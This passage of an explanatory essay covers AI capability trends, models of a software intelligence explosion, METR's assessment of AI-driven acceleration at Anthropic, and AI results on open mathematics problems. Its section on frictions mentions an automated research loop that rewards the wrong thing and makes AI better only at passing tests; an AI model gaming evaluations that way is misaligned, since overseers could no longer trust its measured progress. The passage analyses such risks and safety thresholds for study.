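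The choice of tasks probably flattens the curve further. The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones where a language model would help, which removed many of the likely failures. Models also had to answer in no more than 700 words. A task that takes a person a week usually involves finding information, asking colleagues and revising drafts, whereas the models got the information in the prompt and wrote one short reply. If raters gave the time for the whole job but models did only the writing, task length would be a poor measure of how hard the models' part was.

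OpenAI's internal figures support this suspicion. Those tasks were real work, but agents had to complete them from start to finish. In October, the success rate fell by 11 points, from 46% to 35%, when the estimated task length doubled. The fall would be about eight points on METR's slope and about two on MIT's. Two bands of tasks from one company are weak evidence, but they suggest that a steep curve isn't limited to artificial benchmarks. MIT's flat curve may reflect how well AI writes the text that a job requires more than how well it does the job.

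MIT's data also stop in the third quarter of 2025, so they can't show whether progress has sped up since then, or whether the curve has changed shape as companies have turned models into agents that open files, run software and check their own work. OpenAI's agents gained more than 20 points in seven months of 2026, over twice what the models in MIT's data gained in a year. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that progress on office work sped up as well, but it's a good reason not to assume that the pace of 2024 and 2025 still holds.

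### What would each curve mean for a worker?

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) warned that if METR's pattern held across the economy, AI advances could leave workers "blindsided". The two slopes give a rough estimate of how much time a worker would have.

Going from 10% to 90% success at a task requires the log-odds of success to rise by about 4.4. METR's time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, which raises the log-odds by 1.08 a year given the slope of METR's success curve, so the change would take about four years. At the pace MIT measured, about 0.36 a year, it would take twelve. Both estimates assume that the slope and pace stay the same, and further acceleration would shorten them.

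A programmer on the steep curve could still be surprised, even though the change takes four years. Going from 1% success to 10% would take more than two years, during which the tool would nearly always fail. Two years after that, it would succeed half the time. Someone who checked only occasionally might well call this a breakthrough.

An office worker on the flat curve would instead see AI already producing acceptable drafts for many tasks, both short and long, and each year a few more of those drafts would need no corrections. The worker would have plenty of warning but no obvious kind of written work to move into, because AI would be getting better at all of it.

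Taking on longer projects wouldn't protect either of them for long. AI takes about a year on METR's trend, and about nine months on MIT's, to reach the same success rate on tasks ten times as long.

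## Could AI that does AI research set off a sudden acceleration?

The trends in AI capability come mostly from years when people did the research. If AI took over that work, every improvement in AI would also produce better researchers, a feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. But research tends to get harder as a field advances, so whether progress accelerates suddenly depends on which effect is stronger.

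Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple example to show how progress could speed up or slow down. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of computers and writes one paper a month. The first two papers make its software twice as efficient, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. In this case each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows even as the number of researchers grows.

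Now suppose that each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes a month and a half, the third a little more than a month, and the calculation reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. The doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

Forethought keeps the hardware fixed because chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

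### The feedback equation

Economists express the same idea with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

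While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it increases only if λ is larger than β. This condition is usually written as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles.

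Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes four months. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Ten doublings, which would make the software about a thousand times better, go like this:

| *r* | λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7% longer | 7.5 months | 56 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
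| 1.2 | 0.6 | 7% shorter | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 2 | 1 | 29% shorter | 5 days | 13 months |

At *r* = 1.2 the loop is self-sustaining, and taken literally the equation reaches infinity after about five years. The doubling time would shrink from four months to two over two and a half years, which is very fast progress but leaves plenty of time to notice the acceleration. So a loop can be self-sustaining without being sudden. At *r* = 2 the last five doublings together take only two months, which most people would call sudden.

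A loop can also be sudden without being self-sustaining. In another of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the software becomes about 30 times better in ten months.

Progress might well start that fast, because full automation could increase research effort enormously. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research, models used about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Allowing for error, the estimate ranges from two million to 200 million.

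This assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computation than today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, even ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people until the software became more efficient.

### What is the value of *r*?

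Nobody can yet measure *r* for AI that does all its own research, so researchers estimate it from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast total research effort grew. If software efficiency doubled three times while total research effort doubled twice, *r* was 1.5.

The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* looks at Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI measured each gain in playing strength by the extra computing time that would have produced it, and measured effort by the number of tests. For other kinds of software, it had only an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people publishing in the field.

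| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not distinguishable from 1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Not distinguishable from 1 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 | Not distinguishable from 1 |

Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight because its data are best, while Forethought prefers computer vision because it is closest to modern AI. Both choices are reasonable, but they give estimates of *r* on opposite sides of 1. Estimates for the American economy as a whole are only about 0.3, so software still seems to offer unusually good returns.

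Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Using averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and assuming the first doubling takes four and a half months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months.

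That result depends heavily on λ as well as *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers get in one another's way. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a λ of 0.6. With that figure and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

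Davidson and Houlden reach their own estimate of *r* by starting from the computer-vision figure and adjusting it repeatedly:

1. They start at 1.4, the number of times training efficiency doubled for each doubling of researchers.
2. They double this to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets a company build a more capable model.
3. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools.
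4. They lower it to 3, because a company with fixed hardware couldn't keep adding computers for experiments.
5. They lower it to 1.7, because each past increase in hardware gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, and these would stop.
6. They lower it to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits.

They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the steps are informed guesses, and several of them could each change the answer. Without the second step, for example, the final figure would be 0.6 and the loop would die out.

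It isn't clear what *A* should measure. In the example with papers, better software lets a company run more copies of the same researcher. But most estimates of *r* for AI measure how much compute a company needs to *train* a model of a given ability, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a smarter model is worth. If a million mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, these estimates understate the value of gains in ability.

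Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested equations like this on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in these forecasts. An estimate of *r* slightly above or below 1 is therefore weak evidence for or against an explosion.

### The steps that AI can't do

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed. The automated part now takes 9% of the original time and the rest takes 10%, so a project takes 19% as long as before, a speedup of only 5.3 times.

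| Share of the work AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times overall | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

These figures already account for people using saved time to start more projects. Once AI is fast at most of the work, further speed matters much less than reducing the share that people still have to do. In the 90% row, even an infinitely fast AI can't make research more than ten times faster.

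However, the cap rises as AI gets better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats progress as both letting the same computers do more research and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls from 10% to 5%, the highest possible speed-up rises from 10 to 20 times. A loop that looks tightly limited at first might therefore speed up greatly near the end. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

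The same arithmetic can produce a burst of progress that soon stops, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call a "growth spurt" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose a model's computing costs come equally from two processes, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI makes that process free, total costs only halve. Some improvements also have a low limit. If the low-level code that runs on a company's chips is already 50% efficient, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

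Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when speeding up existing code, and less where it takes many, as with new neural network designs. They also think AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other economically useful work. An explosion in AI's ability to improve algorithms would then look fairly undramatic to most people.

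### Can more thinking make up for limited computing power?

Researchers test ideas about AI by training and running models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company had millions of AI systems doing research but the same computers as before, their experiments might have to wait in a very long queue.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, so extra drivers are no use without extra lorries. When σ is below 1, extra labour helps only up to a ceiling, which disappears when σ is 1 or above.

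If labour and computing power initially have equal weight, unlimited labour can speed up research by at most these amounts:

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | No limit |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gets a maximum speedup of about 30 times for a case like the second row, even with an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs". That would still allow an extraordinary acceleration, whereas a maximum of two would not. σ differs by only about a third between those cases, so an estimate of it would need to be fairly precise to be useful.

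The available estimates are much further apart than that. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) were the first to try to estimate σ for leading AI companies, using how the companies' use of the two inputs changed with their relative prices. In their main model, labour was a good substitute for computing power. When they allowed for experiments growing with the largest models, σ was about zero. The same data therefore support either no bottleneck or an almost complete one. Whitfill and Wu had to construct their own measures of wages and research computing, and they propose randomised trials to settle the question.

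The main question is whether useful experiments have to be large. Better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a fixed size. If experiments on small models can predict what will work in big ones, the same computers can run more and more useful experiments each year as software improves, and computing power becomes less of a bottleneck. But if only experiments near the scale of the best current model are informative, each experiment grows as models do, and a company can't run many more of them than before.

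Forethought thinks small experiments can often be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth as much computing power. Large numbers of AI researchers could also choose better experiments, find bugs before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Improving prompts or tools takes much less computing power than training.

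On the other side, some of the most important ideas don't look very good at small scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones with less. Predicting how a known design will perform is also easier than discovering which new design will be best at a scale nobody has tried.

Ho and Whitfill themselves show how much this could matter for *r* in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives computing power two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. If only labour can grow, its return falls to about a third, which brings *r* below 1. The speed-up has no hard ceiling in this model, but the feedback loop still dies out. The reduction would disappear if better software cut the computing power needed for useful experiments as fast as it cut the computing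 power needed to run AI researchers, because both inputs would then grow together.

Davidson and Houlden take a middle position. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking. Their simple model assumes that labour and computing power are equally important and that the researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and it makes software progress only 15 times faster. Five AI researchers asked about the same scenario expected AI progress as a whole to become from two to 20 times faster.

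### Waiting for training runs

Even with enough computers, a new model takes time to train. Chan and colleagues say the longest training runs can take three months or more. In the worked example with *r* = 2, the tenth doubling takes five days, but the AI researchers can't benefit from a new training method that quickly if they have to wait three months for a model that uses it. They could keep finding improvements during the run, but they wouldn't get any better at finding them.

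A company could respond by shortening its training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, it could train the next model in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing power into it. It could also improve an existing model with further training or better tools. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one. When Davidson and Houlden included retraining in their model, their broad conclusions stayed the same.

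*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a similar change to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which had previously let software improvements take effect without a training run. The correction lowered the model's estimate of the chance of very fast takeoffs. Training time is therefore a much stronger objection to scenarios in which AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman within days than to those in which this takes a year.

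### Other things that could slow the loop

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), list seven possible frictions. For each, they also suggest what might counter it:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs short | Simulations, data that AI generates, methods that need less data |
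| Resources | Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| The current approach | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | Research into new approaches, with help from existing AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | More capable and cheaper AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, or learning from the physical world |
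| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably judge work that is better than any person's | AI that helps people to write tests and give feedback |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits on AI | Commercial and international competition |

The fourth friction is β in the feedback equation. Genewein and colleagues think AI could overcome it, at least for the thinking part of research. It now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many automated researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work.

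Evaluation seems a more serious problem for a loop with no people in it. Each generation of AI has to evaluate whether the next one is better, which is easy when the goal is faster code but much harder when the goal is better judgment. A loop that rewards the wrong thing could spend months making AI better only at passing tests. Genewein and colleagues describe this problem as unsolved.

The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues ask whether a modern AI trained only on science from before Newton could have worked out general relativity, and think this highly improbable. But people also needed centuries of observations and new mathematics to get there. If AI had to do the same, the pace of physical experiments would limit its progress in many sciences. This would slow AI research less, because most of its experiments run on computers.

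Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which of these problems would only slow AI and which would stop it. They suggest that if progress keeps accelerating, people should perhaps expect a series of large changes instead of a single step when AI reaches human level.

### How much acceleration do the models predict?

Davidson and Houlden combined their estimates in thousands of simulations. They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They also assumed that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching its limits, and that *r* would fall steadily along the way. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth.

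Three years of progress is a lot, since it took about that long to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. But it is much less than the overnight transformation Yudkowsky thought possible, and Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a completely new approach to AI. They have little confidence in the exact numbers. Their assumption of fixed hardware is also cautious, because a company with better AI could earn more money and buy more computers. Epoch AI thinks hardware and software improving together could produce accelerating growth much more easily than software alone.

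All of this describes what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask what it would take for acceleration to sustain itself while people are still involved. Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** They put this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
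- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They use 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about four and a half points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which one extra point on the index raises research productivity, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate a gain of about 9%, which gives a product of roughly 0.6. On these figures, the loop isn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computers, though the researchers think it is getting stronger. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the return to research. It would be 11% if the return were 1.4 and 19% if the return were 0.8.

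Cunningham and colleagues published this estimate in September 2026. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from newer measurements inside Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress much more than they had expected. Using a simple model by Davidson, they estimated that superintelligence would arrive in about a year if software improvements alone could sustain the loop.

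## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Those measurements came from METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon graph, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI was the main reason.

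### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to its study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither asked for nor received access to those models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and, partway through the study, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

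Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public. METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

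Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic had reasons both to report a speedup and not to. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Looking fast would help it do that. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down, so a finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace was awkward for him.

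### Where "twice as fast" comes from

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

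Evidence from unreleased models makes it more likely that the change is lasting. In the spring, analysts couldn't tell whether Claude Mythos was a single step up or the start of a steeper trend. METR dated each model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it, so it could include models that were never released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone are still consistent with a single step up at Mythos, but the later internal models are not. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

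Two other findings suggest a smaller acceleration. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later climb look steeper than it was. METR's figure was also only 1.4 when it pooled models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

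Most of the team settled on "about twice", partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR said that 1.3 times or three times wouldn't have surprised it. Even if twice is right, a year at that pace would put Anthropic one year ahead of its old trend, so progress would be faster but without a sudden jump.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. The 80% figure is the hardest of METR's main figures for an outsider to assess, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

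The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at roughly double the earlier pace. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

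METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could depend as much on the policy's wording as on the data.

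### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Other figures from inside Anthropic are much larger. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

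None of these figures measures the same thing as METR's estimate. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, research also depends on computing power for experiments, and better models also depend on computing power for training. A large speedup in coding therefore produces a smaller speedup in research, and a still smaller one in how fast models improve.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to use the increase in code to estimate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work as a whole (Kwa, 2026). In his simplest model, uplift is *M*^β, where *M* is the factor by which the amount of code increased and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *M* is 8 and β is one half, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

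This model assumes that code can make up for a shortage of other work to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1). Kwa found that other assumptions hardly change the answer:

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding itself | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

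In the first row, extra code isn't much use without more thinking, so researchers move most of their time to other work. To write eight times as much code in the time left, they would need coding to be enormously faster. In the last row, code can replace almost anything else, so they spend nearly all their time on it and need only a modest speed-up to write eight times as much.

The calculation is less reliable if the new code is worth less than the old. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value, assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page that shows how a project's tasks depend on one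 another. He settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Kwa converts uplift into research speed using Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that speed scales with uplift to the power of 0.55, because research also depends on computing power. By this rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its speed.

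Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result and arrives at a much larger uplift:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If software had been responsible for half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
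2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' labour must increase by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need still more help just to keep up the pace, so Cotra guesses that uplift is now around ten.

An uplift of ten would be like giving every researcher ten days of working time each calendar day, which is more than a company could get by giving each of them nine assistants. Cotra notes that her figure fits the staff's own estimate of 12 surprisingly well.

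This agreement is weak support, because emoji votes are poor data and Cotra's result depends heavily on her starting pace. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR also considered possible, and software accounted for half of past progress, the first two steps would give an uplift of about 2.6 instead of nine. Kwa's estimate also covers only help with code in the spring, while Cotra's covers all kinds of help in October. Even so, the gap between 2.5 and ten is too large to treat researcher uplift as known.

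### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

METR has good reason to distrust self-reports. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39%), but they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

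This trial, which sceptics still sometimes cite, is out of date. It tested the tools of early 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour, on developers working in code they already knew well. METR began repeating the trial with newer tools in August 2025, and the estimated effect changed from a slowdown to a speedup. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and that 47 new ones finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals still included a small slowdown.

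METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the experiment no longer measured them reliably. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put more people off. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Trials like this are getting harder to run because fewer developers each year are willing to work without AI.

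METR therefore went back to asking people, but with more careful questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers, and distinguished *speed* from *value*. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful a person's work has become. Someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed, but hardly any value if the project didn't need a dashboard.

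The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR worded the question. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two, and was confident both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

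Anthropic has used weaker surveys to judge its own risks. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

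In a newer study design, nobody has to work without AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants eight hours to make the same program for training a model run faster. Some used Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and AI does best on tasks like this one, where results are easy to measure. But the speed-up is in addition to any help Opus 4.6 already gave, and it is based on measured time rather than people's impressions.

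### How well does AI do research alone?

Results are much less impressive when AI works on its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, and thought it was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

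### Do these findings conflict?

AI can speed up a laboratory without being able to replace the people who run it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. The researchers still choose the ideas and throw out the bad results. An agent that sticks with a poor first attempt wastes some of their time, but the laboratory still benefits overall if the agent's next ten experiments take little effort and one of them works.

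This explanation fits METR's account of Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

The largest estimates of uplift are harder to reconcile with the tests. Any judgments that AI can't speed up limit the total gain, so Cotra's figure of ten would require either that these judgments take up no more than a tenth of the job or that quick experiments replace much of the judgment. The second is possible, since a researcher who can test twenty ideas in a day has less need to guess the best one. But agents struggle to pick out what matters, which is a reason to favour the lower estimates, at least until somebody measures the uplift inside a leading company.

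Tests of public models also lag behind the laboratories' newest models, because Anthropic's staff can use new models before the public can, including some that never go on sale. If the newest internal models have become good at choosing ideas, public tests would show it only months later.

The share of research that still needs people matters more to the feedback loop than the present speed-up does. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined, so outsiders can't tell whether human judgment was one of them.

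## Has AI begun to solve hard problems all at once?

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI can suddenly solve problems that people have failed to solve for generations. In July 2025, the best models solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier. It also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, as henry reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

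FrontierMath problems have known answers, so solving them adds nothing to mathematics. But AI settled its first prominent open problem more than three months before Astra came out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that he had thought there might be a larger gap between solving FrontierMath problems and producing new insights.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

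| Date | What AI did |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| May 2026 | Disproved the unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry |
| June 2026 | Passed seven of ten research problems in a test called First Proof |
| August 2026 | Solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems |
| September 2026 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
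| October 2026 | Produced results on 372 open problems, then proved the local smoothing conjecture |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with a mathematician |

Olympiad problems are hard, but talented teenagers can solve them in a few hours. The unit-distance conjecture is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes AI's disproof of the conjecture as the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if people had done it alone. The disproof came after months of lesser advances.

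In June, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the First Proof answers. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems received a passing grade across four AI systems. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) on 1 August.

The sequence took sixteen months, and AI went from solving its first prominent open problem to solving the most famous one in six of those months. This fits Paul Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes first. But the worse versions came only weeks or months earlier, which gave mathematicians little time to prepare.

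### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question lie in a vertical strip, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all lie on its centre line. The closer they are to that line, the closer the number of primes stays to the standard estimate.

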